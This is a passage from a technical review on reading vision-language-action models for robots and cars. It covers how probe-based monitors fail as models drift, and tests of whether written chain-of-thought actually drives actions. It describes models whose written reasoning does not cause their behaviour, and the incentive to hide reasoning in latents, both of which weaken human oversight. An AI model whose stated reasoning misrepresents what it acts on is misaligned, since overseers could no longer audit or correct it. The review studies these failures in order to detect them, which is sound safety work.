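Because *A* and *B* are refitted at every checkpoint, the curve shows what a newly fitted probe could recover. A probe fitted at an earlier checkpoint may fail much sooner. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. Rotating the latents back undid only about half of the drift. The rest required a more general linear correction in 16 to 64 dimensions.

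If π0 drifts at a similar rate, a probe fitted before fine-tuning would become useless well before the first measurement at 5,000 steps. A developer who uses probes to monitor a robot should therefore check the probes after every update, even if training preserves the concepts themselves.

### When change is not loss

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, include the step that is missing from Xu and colleagues' curve. They compare the original VLM, the VLA after its general robot training, and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO, for both π0.5 and OpenVLA. Their measure is CKA, the comparison of arrangements described earlier:

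CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

The rows of *X* and *Y* are the mean-centred latents for the same inputs at two stages. In π0.5, the latents at text positions changed most. OpenVLA largely kept the arrangement of its text latents and reorganised those at image positions.

CKA can't establish that OpenVLA is still readable or that π0.5 isn't. If training rotates all the latents in the same way, CKA stays at exactly 1, but a probe fitted before training will point in the wrong direction. Changes in a few high-variance directions can also lower CKA, even if the direction for "cup" stays the same. Shi and colleagues warn against treating CKA as a measure of language understanding, and they had no baseline from random latents.

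Some of the changes from robot training also help an auditor. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) found that probes for how far a task had advanced worked better on π0.5 than on PaliGemma, the VLM from which it started. Robot training had made it easier to read from the network whether the robot was about to fail.

*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) found a similar gain in most of the models it tested. It uses a backbone's latents as keys to look up similar moments in stored demonstrations, and measures how well a robot performs by retrieval alone. Fine-tuning on LIBERO generally produced better keys, especially for altered scenes. π0 was an exception, and its score on LIBERO fell from 86.9% to 17.9%. This may be partly because its backbone learns only from the action expert's error. Xu and colleagues' curve is for π0, which seems to do unusually badly under fine-tuning, so it isn't safe to assume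 that π0.5 or π0.7 would show the same curve.

### Verbs that disappear from the action vocabulary

Some linguistic structure can disappear before the VLA is trained. A model that outputs movements as tokens needs a tokeniser, which compresses a short movement into a few symbols. Designers usually judge a tokeniser by how accurately it reconstructs the movement. This doesn't measure how well the symbols match verbs, because numerically close movements can need different verbs and very different paths can both count as "put".

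*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a robot arm's movements reveal about the verb in its instruction, using 27,271 recordings of a real arm and 17 verbs. Without the movement, the uncertainty about the verb is 2.717 bits. The reduction in uncertainty was estimated from the errors of a classifier that predicts the verb in recordings it has not seen. The raw movements reduced it by 1.26 bits, the first and last camera images, which show the result of the movement, by 1.48 bits, and movements and images together by 1.54 bits. Most of what a movement reveals about the verb is therefore also visible in the images, but about 0.06 bits are not, and most of that concerns "move" and "put".

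All three types of tokeniser lost verb information, and they generally lost more under stronger compression. The first type divides each dimension of movement into fixed bins, the second is FAST, which π0.5 uses, and the third is VQ-VAE, which learns a codebook of typical movements.

Li and colleagues then changed how the VQ-VAE learns. Their version, SALT, passes the compressed movement to a frozen language model, which has to produce the instruction that went with it. The total loss is

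*L* = *L*(reconstruction) + *L*(codebook) + *λ L*(instruction),

where *λ* sets the weight of the new term. The language model's weights never change, so the only way to reduce the instruction error is to choose better codes. Once the tokeniser is finished, they discard the language model and train the VLA as usual.

In simulation, the resulting robot succeeded in 71.9% of 96 attempts, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary VQ-VAE and 31.2% for FAST. Reconstruction became slightly less accurate, but the codes became easier to name. When one code occurred, the verb was "flip" 98% of the time. Another code stood for turning and covered recordings with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same motion without using the word.

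The success rates are clearer than the explanation for them. SALT's codes reached 39.1 on a score that gives rare and common verbs equal weight, compared with 37.3 for the ordinary VQ-VAE and 53.0 for raw movements. That gain of about two points seems small beside the 29-point gain in success, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. Perhaps it helps the VLA to have one code to associate with "flip" instead of several general-purpose ones.

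The classifier scores depend on how easily the verb can be extracted, as well as on how much information about the verb remains. On plain accuracy, SALT's codes score slightly higher than the raw movements (58.7% against 58.0%), although they are computed from those movements and so can't contain more information. SALT must therefore have made the verb easier to extract. The other tokenisers may have made it harder to extract, as well as discarding some information about it. Easier extraction also helps a person who wants to read the codes. The test used a model with half a billion parameters and four simulated tasks, so it is unknown whether the result holds for larger models and real robots.

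### Forgetting how to answer

Most papers measure erosion in the backbone by asking the model questions about images before and after robot training, and scores often drop sharply. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL on robot data alone. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several published VLAs and its own model, VLM2VLA. *Bring Back Language to Actions* tested two descendants of PaliGemma.

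| Original VLM → VLA | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL → same model after robot data only | POPE (is this object in the image?) | 88.87% | 0.04% | Yu and colleagues |
| Prismatic → OpenVLA | TextVQA (reading text in images) | 42.5% | 0% | Hancock and colleagues |
| PaliGemma → π0-FAST | VQAv2 (general questions) | 53.8% | 9.9% | *Bring Back Language to Actions* |
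| PaliGemma → π0.5 | VQAv2 | 53.8% | 8.2% | *Bring Back Language to Actions* |
| Gemma-3-12B → VLM2VLA | TextVQA | 68.9% | 64.9% | Hancock and colleagues |

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, but the most extreme scores are poor evidence that the concepts are gone. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model guessing without the image would get about 50%. A score of 0.04% suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers. Shi and colleagues also argue that bad text from VLAs generally can come from a mismatch in output format as well as from lost grounding.

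OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve benchmarks in Hancock and colleagues' comparison, including the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test. On the Chinese version, it scored 43.0%, not very far below the 55.7% of the VLM it came from. A model that had lost the relevant visual concepts could not score that high. One possible reason for the difference between the two versions is that OpenVLA learned to answer English instructions with movement tokens, and Chinese questions don't trigger that response. Its text latents had also largely kept their arrangement by Shi and colleagues' measure.

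π0.5 shows a milder version of the same thing. Asked to describe a scene, it produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", which suit the picture but don't form a description. The stage of training matters too. In *PriorVLA* (2026), a VLA still answered coherently after its general robot training and wrote unreadable text only after full fine-tuning for particular tasks, though the evidence consists of a few examples.

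*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in the representations. Its experiments train a model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tune it on data that omits some of the grammar's rules. A probe learns to read a symbol from the model's representations of sequences that use only the remaining rules, and is then tested on sequences that use the omitted ones. High accuracy means that the model still represents the omitted material in the same form as the rest.

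This experiment would be worth repeating on a VLA. Researchers could fit a probe for "fragile" on objects that appear in the robot data, such as cups and plates, and test it on objects that don't, such as light bulbs and eggs. If the probe works on the VLM but fails on the VLA, robot training has weakened the concept for objects outside the robot data, where monitoring would most depend on it.

### Remedies and how researchers tested them

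Most remedies aim at better robots, so their designers test whether the robot succeeds at unfamiliar tasks and perhaps whether it can answer questions. Good results on these tests don't establish that a tool for reading the planner's internal concepts will work.

#### Anchoring the latents during training

Xu and colleagues also propose a remedy for the problem they diagnose. During fine-tuning, they add a loss that pulls the action latents towards the instruction's embedding in a frozen text encoder. Alone, this loss would encourage the model to ignore physical detail, because an instruction about a cup can be the same wherever the cup stands. They therefore split each averaged latent into a shared part, which has to match the instruction, and a private part for everything else. A decoder must rebuild the latent from both parts. They remove all these additions after training, so the robot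 runs exactly as before.

π0's success rate rose only from 88.5% to 90.8% on LIBERO, but from 36.0% to 40.5% on LIBERO-Pro. It rose much more on a real two-armed robot, from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks and from 49.5% to 71.0% on unfamiliar ones, with 20 trials per condition.

Xu and colleagues show a two-dimensional map of the latents themselves, which again cluster by task. This is weak evidence that the latents are readable, because the extra loss uses task labels and directly rewards such clusters. Latents could form ten clusters for ten tasks without any direction that represents "bowl". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss ignores the meaning of individual words.

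They also compared several text encoders as anchors. An encoder trained only on text helped less than every encoder trained on text with images or video, and the most helpful one was trained on first-person videos of hands handling objects. Text alone therefore seems to anchor movements less well than text already tied to how things look and move.

#### Actions written as language

Hancock and colleagues argue that forgetting comes from the mismatch between robot data and the VLM's original training data. They remove the mismatch by rewriting the robot data as text. Their model, VLM2VLA, first writes a subtask, then a rough plan such as "move primarily downward and slightly right", and finally the movements as ordinary numbers.

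VLM2VLA can train Gemma-3 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because the training targets resemble what the model already produces. LoRA freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction *BA*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices with few parameters. The trained model kept over 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images.

In an ablation, Hancock and colleagues replaced the digits used to write the robot's movements with the ten tokens that Gemma-3 was least likely to produce, and kept everything else the same. This version answered questions about as well as the version with digits, scoring 64.2% on TextVQA compared with 64.9%. But when the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, it succeeded in 30% of 30 trials, compared with 60% for the version with digits. Hancock and colleagues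 suggest that the model's knowledge had become disconnected from its action tokens.

The version with arbitrary tokens also did worse on complicated tasks with familiar objects, so part of the gap may be because it was a less capable controller. The result still shows that good answers about images don't guarantee that the robot can act on the same knowledge.

VLM2VLA describes its movements in words, which makes its output unusually easy to inspect, although the meaning of written messages can drift in later training. Hancock and colleagues did not test its latents. The design also has practical drawbacks. A typical cycle of action generation took 6.1 seconds, the robot could not rotate its gripper, and a separate Gemini model had to decide when each subtask was complete.

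#### Merging weights with the original VLM

For a VLA that has already forgotten how to answer, *Bring Back Language to Actions* offers a repair. Let Δ be the change that robot training made to one weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple changes, in order of size:

Δ = Σ *σₖ uₖ vₖ*ᵀ.

The merged model uses

*W*(merged) = *W*(VLM) + Σ *αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖ*ᵀ,

with a coefficient *αₖ* between 0 and 1 for each change. At 0, the change disappears, and at 1, it stays in full. The original weights are fixed, so the procedure learns only these coefficients, about 380,000 of them for a network with some 3 billion parameters. It adjusts them until the model writes captions like PaliGemma and moves like the VLA.

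The merged π0.5 scored 48.7% on VQAv2, up from 8.2%, and its success rate on three sets of LIBERO tasks stayed within three points of the original model's. π0-FAST recovered less, reaching 28.9%, and its success rate fell by about nine points. Simply averaging the two sets of weights restored some language ability but left the robot unable to complete any task.

The paper also concludes that language depends on a few directions and action on many. This comes from runs that kept only the largest changes to each matrix and reset the rest. With 16 changes per matrix, captions were about as good as with all of them, but the robot always failed. It needed 1,024 to succeed more than 90% of the time. The result for action is convincing, but the result for language is less so, because a model that keeps only 16 changes per matrix is mostly PaliGemma again, and PaliGemma already writes good captions.

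The merged model's answers may not show what the original VLA represented. The repair takes weights from the VLM, so a correct answer about a hot pan may come from those weights, even if nothing in the original VLA represented the heat. To find out, an auditor has to read the original's latents. The paper tested only answers and task success.

#### Freezing or shielding the backbone

A frozen backbone keeps every reader valid, but a robot built on one usually performs worse. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* shows why. In one of the few evaluations of remedies on latents, it uses CKA to measure how far the text latents have moved from the VLM's, and linear probes to measure how well the correct movement can be predicted from them. Ordinary imitation learning destroyed the original arrangement. The frozen backbone preserved it but gained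 no information about movements, and mixing text data into training had a similar result. Only the method that anchored the latents to the original ones both preserved the arrangement and performed well on tasks. These measurements are better evidence of readability than a success rate, but they don't establish that any particular concept survived.

Yu and colleagues avoid choosing between freezing the VLM and training it by using two copies. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot and can attend to the frozen copy's latents at every layer. With Qwen3-VL, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55% to about 65%. Readers built for the original VLM work as well on the frozen copy as on the original, because the two are identical. But they show only what information the trainable copy could have used. The evaluation measured task success and did not test which information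 the trainable copy used.

A cheaper form of protection is the stopped gradient that π0.7 uses, known as knowledge insulation. *FineART* (2026), a project on two-armed robots, spells out the mechanism. Where the action expert attends to the backbone, each latent *x* passes through a function sg with

sg(*x*) = *x*, but ∂sg(*x*)/∂*x* = 0.

Latents pass forward unchanged, but no gradients pass back. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) credits this technique with avoiding the decline in instruction following seen in π0.

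*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* considers knowledge insulation the clearest controlled result on the subject. The original proposal, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), combines the stopped gradient with training the backbone on movement tokens and mixing in text and image data, so the robot's improvement can't be attributed to the stopped gradient alone. Concept readers fitted before robot training still need checking, because the backbone keeps learning.

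#### Mixing in text data

Results for text data conflict more than those for any other remedy. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that a VLA trained on both robot data and image-text data scored only slightly below its original VLM on most benchmarks, while training on robot data alone caused severe forgetting. Yet Yu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data equally, and the model's abilities still collapsed. In tests by Hancock and colleagues, MolmoAct scored 57.5% on TextVQA and π0.5 scored only 10.0%, although both were trained partly on text data.

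The timing of the tests may explain part of this. Xiaomi's developers tested their model straight after joint training, before any later stage could undo the benefit. The choice of data may also matter. Xiaomi's mixture included questions and descriptions made from the robot's own recordings, and these link words to the scenes where the robot works. Captions of holiday photographs might preserve only a general ability to talk about pictures.

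*LangForce* suggests that training on extra text may not always be necessary. It trains the model's actions to depend on the instruction, and reports that the model keeps its general ability to answer questions. Its designers reason that a model's language representations can't collapse while the model needs them to choose a movement.

### Words that lose their connection to the movement

The erosion that Xu and colleagues measured does not necessarily contradict Häon and colleagues' finding that PaliGemma and π0 have similar shares of neurons associated with recognisable words. Häon and colleagues examined fixed weights in the backbone, while Xu and colleagues examined latents that probably belong to the action expert. A word-like direction can remain in the backbone while the expert uses it less and less.

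A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *s* be the strength of "bowl" in a backbone latent, and let the expert multiply it by a weight *g*, so that the word contributes *gs* to the movement. The corrections that reach the two quantities are

∂*L*/∂*g* = *s* · ∂*L*/∂(*gs*)  and  ∂*L*/∂*s* = *g* · ∂*L*/∂(*gs*).

If the scene already reveals the task, the robot doesn't need the word, and training may shrink *g*. As *g* approaches zero, the correction to *s* does too, and the concept would stop changing. A probe on the backbone would then still read "bowl" correctly even though the robot no longer acts on it. Real networks have many such paths, and nobody has tested whether this happened in π0.

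That explanation is incomplete, because models sometimes use the latents they preserve. OpenVLA kept the arrangement of its text latents, and when Shi and colleagues stopped its movement tokens from attending to the text, success fell to 0% on all four sets of LIBERO tasks. They blocked the fixed wording of the prompt along with the instruction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the task description. In π0.5, whose text latents had changed much more, the same intervention left success on LIBERO-Goal at 96.5% but reduced success on the longer LIBERO-10 tasks from 93.5% to 39.0%.

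To find out what happened to a concept, an auditor needs three measurements at each checkpoint: the old reader's accuracy, a refitted reader's accuracy, and how much patching the concept's latents changes the robot's movement. The table shows how to interpret the main combinations of results.

| Old reader | Refitted reader | Effect of patching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Large | The concept survived in the same form |
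| Fails | Works | Large | The concept survived in a new form |
| Works | Works | None | The concept is present but disconnected from the movement |
| Fails | Fails | None | The concept is gone, or neither reader can find it |

Xu and colleagues' curve corresponds to the second column, but for whole instructions instead of single concepts. None of these studies followed all three measurements through robot training. Question-answering benchmarks are least likely to detect the state in the third row, because a model in that state could describe the bowl correctly while its arm reached for something else.

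## Testing whether written reasoning drives the action

Some VLAs describe the scene and their plan in text before they move. This text, called embodied chain of thought, is the most legible part of any system discussed so far because it can be read without a probe. For example, a kitchen robot might write that the stove is on the right and that its knob has to be turned, and then reach for the knob.

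The reasoning a planner writes may not be the reason for its movement, though people naturally read it that way. One network produces both the text and the movement, and it may have based the movement on information the text never mentions. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. This is a causal property, so the test is to edit the text, keep everything else the same, and check whether the action changes to match.

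### Editing the text

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. They used the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, in which only language identifies the goal. They replaced each object's name with that of another object, so that "turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this edit in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 simulated episodes for each combination.

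| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the correct instruction, then inserted | 59.3% |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, and only the inserted reasoning still named the right object. Success rose on all ten tasks, by an average of 47.8 percentage points, so the movements did depend on what the reasoning was about. They didn't depend on it entirely, because success was still 38.0 points below normal. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring it to within 5–15 points.

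The second row probably understates the influence of the text. Most of the replacement names were for objects that weren't in the scene, so the robot often could not have done what the edited reasoning described. In other sets of LIBERO tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, swapping names lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points.

When a robot's actions depend on its written reasoning, people can correct the robot by changing that reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues, who introduced embodied chain of thought, rewrote a robot's reasoning after human feedback and raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80% (cited in Trinh et al.). The same dependence means that incorrect reasoning can mislead the robot.

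#### The same test on cars

Driving models give a less encouraging picture. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four VLAs that output a path for a car. A path can shift a little after any change of wording, so they also reworded each text without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is then

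Δ = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after rewording, original path),

where *D* is the average distance between two paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and rewording it moves the path by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6.

The table gives the average effects in metres. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras, and they compare the other effects with this distance.

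| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
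| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its content had fairly little effect on their output. This is expected for ORION because its planner receives a single planning latent instead of the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model whose output changed substantially with all three changes of meaning, and even then the largest effect was a fifth of that of blanking the cameras.

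That fraction may understate how much the text matters, because blanking the cameras is a drastic intervention and moving around a parked truck shifts a car by perhaps a metre. An edited text also contradicts what the cameras show, and a car should ignore the sentence "the path ahead is clear" when a pedestrian is in front of it. A small effect therefore shows that the text has little control over the path, which may be safer in such cases but makes the text less useful for auditing the car.

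Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning moved its path hardly more than rewording that reasoning did. The model apparently doesn't need the text, although false text can still push its path off course.

### Why matching text is not enough

An easier check is to compare the text with the action. Manalu and colleagues did this for scenes in which the model had written that it would go left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be due to bends in the road, because a car that nudges left in its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of its original heading. But bends alone should not have erased the difference between the "left" and "right" scenes, whose typical endpoints were only 1 centimetre apart.

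Whether a model's text matches its driving is evidently separate from how much the text's meaning influences that driving. The model whose text matched its driving was mostly unaffected by the text's meaning, while the model most sensitive to meaning often drove contrary to its text.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the distinction precise. Let *o* be what the car observes and *a* the path it outputs. Between them the model writes a description of the scene *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a decision *z*₃, such as "yield" or "turn right". In an ideally faithful model, each step depends only on the one before:

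*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) *p*(*a* | *z*₃).

If a model's observation can affect its path only through its decision, overwriting that decision with "turn right" has to produce a right turn.

To define consistency, they check five pairs: the observation with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, and the path with both the decision and the justification. Let *R*(*u*, *v*) be 1 if *v* fits *u* and 0 if it doesn't. The whole trace is consistent if the product

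*F* = ∏ *R*(*u*, *v*)

equals 1, so a single mismatch makes it 0.

Faithfulness in this sense requires consistency. If each step comes only from the step before it, everything in a later step must trace back to the earlier ones, and a perfect judge would find no mismatch. So if a car writes "slow down" and then accelerates, its reasoning is not fully faithful, and an observer can detect this without editing anything.

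It isn't sufficient, because a model can write the right text without using it. Suppose one part of a network detects a cyclist and brakes. Another part detects the same cyclist and writes that there is a cyclist ahead and the car should brake. All five pairs match, so *F* = 1. But if a tester replaces the text with "the road is clear, accelerate", the car still brakes:

*p*(*a* | do(*z*), *o*) = *p*(*a* | *o*),

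where do(*z*) means that somebody has set the text from outside. No number of unedited examples can distinguish this network from a faithful one.

The argument for necessity assumes that steps which depend on each other also make sense together. But a model that reliably turned left after writing "turn right" would fail the consistency check even though its text controlled the car. The definition of faithfulness is also too strict for any real driver to satisfy. The word "yield" doesn't give the distance to the crossing, so the part that computes the path also has to use the cameras. A more realistic standard is that the text determines the decision and the cameras supply the details, and editing the written decision tests whether a model meets that standard.

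### Training a model to be consistent

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a driving model for the accuracy of its path, so its text may or may not match that path. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after this training. An annotator viewed the camera image with both versions' texts and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene.

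The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the later model's reasoning. But it also often improved when the reasoning had not changed, when neither text fitted the scene, and even when the earlier model's text was better, so better driving is poor evidence of better reasoning. The study supports few other conclusions, because its 200 samples were split into so many groups that each contains few, and nobody edited the texts to see whether the path changed. Reinforcement learning could also have made the path more accurate by improving the fine control of the car, without changing how the model used its text.

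Their remedy is Pinocchio, a critic that judges whether each of the five pairs is consistent. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples, some deliberately corrupted, as consistent or inconsistent, and trained a much smaller VLM to reproduce the labels. Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent examples, was 87%. It did worst on pairs that involve the scene description.

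Reinforcement learning then used the reward

−(path error) + Σ log *c*(*u*, *v*),

plus a term for keeping to the required format. Here *c*(*u*, *v*) is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a pair is consistent. The logarithm punishes clear mismatches heavily: a pair rated 0.9 costs about 0.1, while one rated 0.1 costs 2.3.

On about 20,000 German driving scenes, with training data from the United States, the results were as follows.

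| Training | Average path error | Traces with all five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for the path and for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for the path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Consistency rose a good deal, and the path got slightly worse. But Gemini labeled the critic's training data and also evaluated the final results, so some of the gain in consistency may reflect Gemini's particular criteria for it.

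Foutter and colleagues also tested whether consistent reasoning helps in rare situations. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave both a suitable explanation and a matching response in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the low scores are more informative than the difference between them, since every model failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

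One of the comparison models comes closer to the causal test because its reward depended on what happened when other reasoning was swapped in. It reached 43.9% consistency, practically the same as the model rewarded only for its path. This doesn't show that the method failed, since the reward was meant to increase the reasoning's influence and the score measured only agreement. An editing test on both this model and the one trained with Pinocchio would show whether either reward had increased the text's influence.

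#### Choosing the action that fits the text

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, make a robot's movements better match its written plans without further training. They found that the robot's plans were right on all the familiar tasks in one test set, and that most failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. For example, the robot might write that it will pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. Their method samples several candidate movements from the model, simulates each one, and has a separate VLM choose the one whose outcome best fits the plan. Success rose by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways.

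They define faithfulness as a match between plan and outcome, which by itself is only consistency. But their procedure also gives the text a causal role, because a different plan would lead the VLM to choose a different candidate, provided the robot had produced a suitable one. They ran the experiments in simulation, where they could try each candidate in a copy of the environment. A real robot would need a world model to predict the outcomes, and the choice would be only as good as those predictions.

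### When the explanation and the path change together

A driving model's written reasoning could still provide a useful warning sign even if it doesn't control the steering. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the camera images of 1,996 driving scenes and ran Alpamayo R1 on the clean and altered versions. The model's explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it changed, the path deviated by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

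These distances appear to combine the differences at all 64 points of a path. If so, 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres at each point, and the ratio between the distances is unchanged.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered the images but did not edit the text, so they did not directly test whether the text affects the action. Fog could hide the car ahead from both the part of the network that writes and the part that steers, changing both outputs without either affecting the other. They call the link correlational.

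Differences in random noise may also cause the paths to deviate. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but the model uses random numbers both to write its text and to generate its path. If a changed explanation has a different number of words, the path can start from different noise and so differ even if the explanation's meaning has no effect. This would fit the small rise in average error against the route actually driven, which was at most 0.30 metres under any disturbance. Many of the deviating paths must therefore have been about as good as the originals. Running the clean images several times with different noise would show how much of the 5.3 this explains.

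When the explanation changed, a large deviation occurred 83% of the time, and these changes caught 65% of all large deviations. This warning signal worked best in light fog and slight noise. It worked worst in heavy noise, where the model kept writing fluent sentences about a road that was barely visible in the image. A car in use has no clean copy of the image for comparison, so a practical alarm would have to look for sudden changes in the explanation from one moment to the next.

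Priyadershi and Frtunikj also stopped the model from writing its explanation, and the average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. So the text contributes something. Its meaning could help, writing it could give the network more computation before it steers, or the network could do worse without text only because it always had text there in training.

### Taking the text out of the action's path

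*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of learning to write reasoning from the benefit of reading that reasoning. It starts from a common design in which a backbone writes the reasoning and an action expert produces the movement by flow matching. Each training example is a sequence containing the context *c* (the images, the instruction and any stored history), the reasoning *r*, and a tokenized version of the movement. As in π0.5, the backbone learns to predict the text and the movement tokens, while the expert learns to produce the movement itself.

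In the ordinary version, the expert can attend to both *c* and the written reasoning *r*. TacitVLA only blocks the expert's attention to *r*, and keeps the data, sequence, loss and optimiser the same. The ordinary model therefore learns π(*a* | *c*, *r*), while TacitVLA learns π(*a* | *c*). Training on the reasoning still shapes the backbone's latents, which the expert uses.

A third version, with no training on reasoning, shows what that training is worth.

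| Test | No reasoning | Expert reads the reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes), success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Time per decision on LIBERO | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Time per decision in driving | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

Nearly all the benefit came from learning to write the reasoning, and reading it added almost nothing. This makes sense because the model generates *r* from *c* when the robot is running, so the text can't contain any information that the context lacked. It can only organise that information, which the backbone had already learned to do.

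Training on written reasoning improved the latents that the expert uses, which suggests that these latents now hold something like the content of the reasoning in a usable form. A probe might find it there. But the text can no longer cause the movement it accompanies. Editing the text would have no effect on the movement, even though the two might agree nearly every time.

Lu and colleagues mention that TacitVLA could still write its reasoning while the robot moves, to help people interpret it, but they leave this for future work. As with the SmartVault's reporter, nothing would guarantee that the text describes what the planner acted on.

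#### Text as memory

On some tasks, the robot needs the text. In Press Button, it has to press a button a certain number of times, but the camera image doesn't show how many presses it has already made. The model keeps a written ledger of the subtasks it has attempted and uses it as input to every later decision. TacitVLA succeeded in 74.3% of attempts, and the version that also read its current reasoning succeeded in 73.3%. The version with neither reasoning nor a ledger succeeded in 7.7%.

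TacitVLA writes each entry while the robot makes the current movement. On a set of counting tasks, writing an entry took 93 milliseconds and the movement took 800 milliseconds, so the robot never had to wait.

The ledger is much better to audit than the reasoning about the current step, because it holds information that the model can't get from anywhere else, so the robot's movement has to depend on it. An auditor could also test this easily by deleting one entry and checking whether the robot presses the button once more than it should.

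#### The incentive to drop the text

On LIBERO, the robot had 250 milliseconds to make each decision. TacitVLA met that deadline, but the version that waited for its written reasoning did not. Writing the reasoning took 53% to 70% of the time per decision on LIBERO and in driving. Lu and colleagues cite earlier models that made only 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second with embodied chain of thought, compared with 3 to 4 for the same design without it.

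Removing the text from the steps that produce the action therefore makes the robot faster, with almost no loss on benchmarks. It also removes a point where people could correct the plan before the robot moves, which task success rates don't measure. Unless customers or regulators ask for text that drives the action, developers will probably keep text mainly as a training target, a memory, or commentary for the people watching.

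### Reasoning in latents, with a translator attached

Another way to save time is to keep the reasoning but stop putting it into words. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaces a written chain of about 250 tokens with six continuous latents, and cuts the time per decision by up to 89.3% compared with a larger model that writes out its reasoning. It also trains a verbaliser, a small language model that turns the six latents back into text. This seems to give an auditor a way to read the reasoning, but whether it does depends on what the verbaliser learns and which latents it takes as input.

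Training begins with a teacher that writes several chains of reasoning for the same situation and gets a reward for each. Huang and colleagues keep the best, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻. The student produces its latents *z*, and the verbaliser computes how probable each chain is given *z*. The loss is

*L*(verb) = −E log σ( *β* [ log *p*(τ⁺ | *z*)/*p*₀(τ⁺) − log *p*(τ⁻ | *z*)/*p*₀(τ⁻) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, *β* is 0.1, and *p*₀ is the probability that the verbaliser would give the chain without seeing the latents. If the latents make the good chain four times as probable and the bad chain half as probable, the bracket is log 8, or 2.08, and the loss is 0.59. If they change neither probability, the loss is 0.69.

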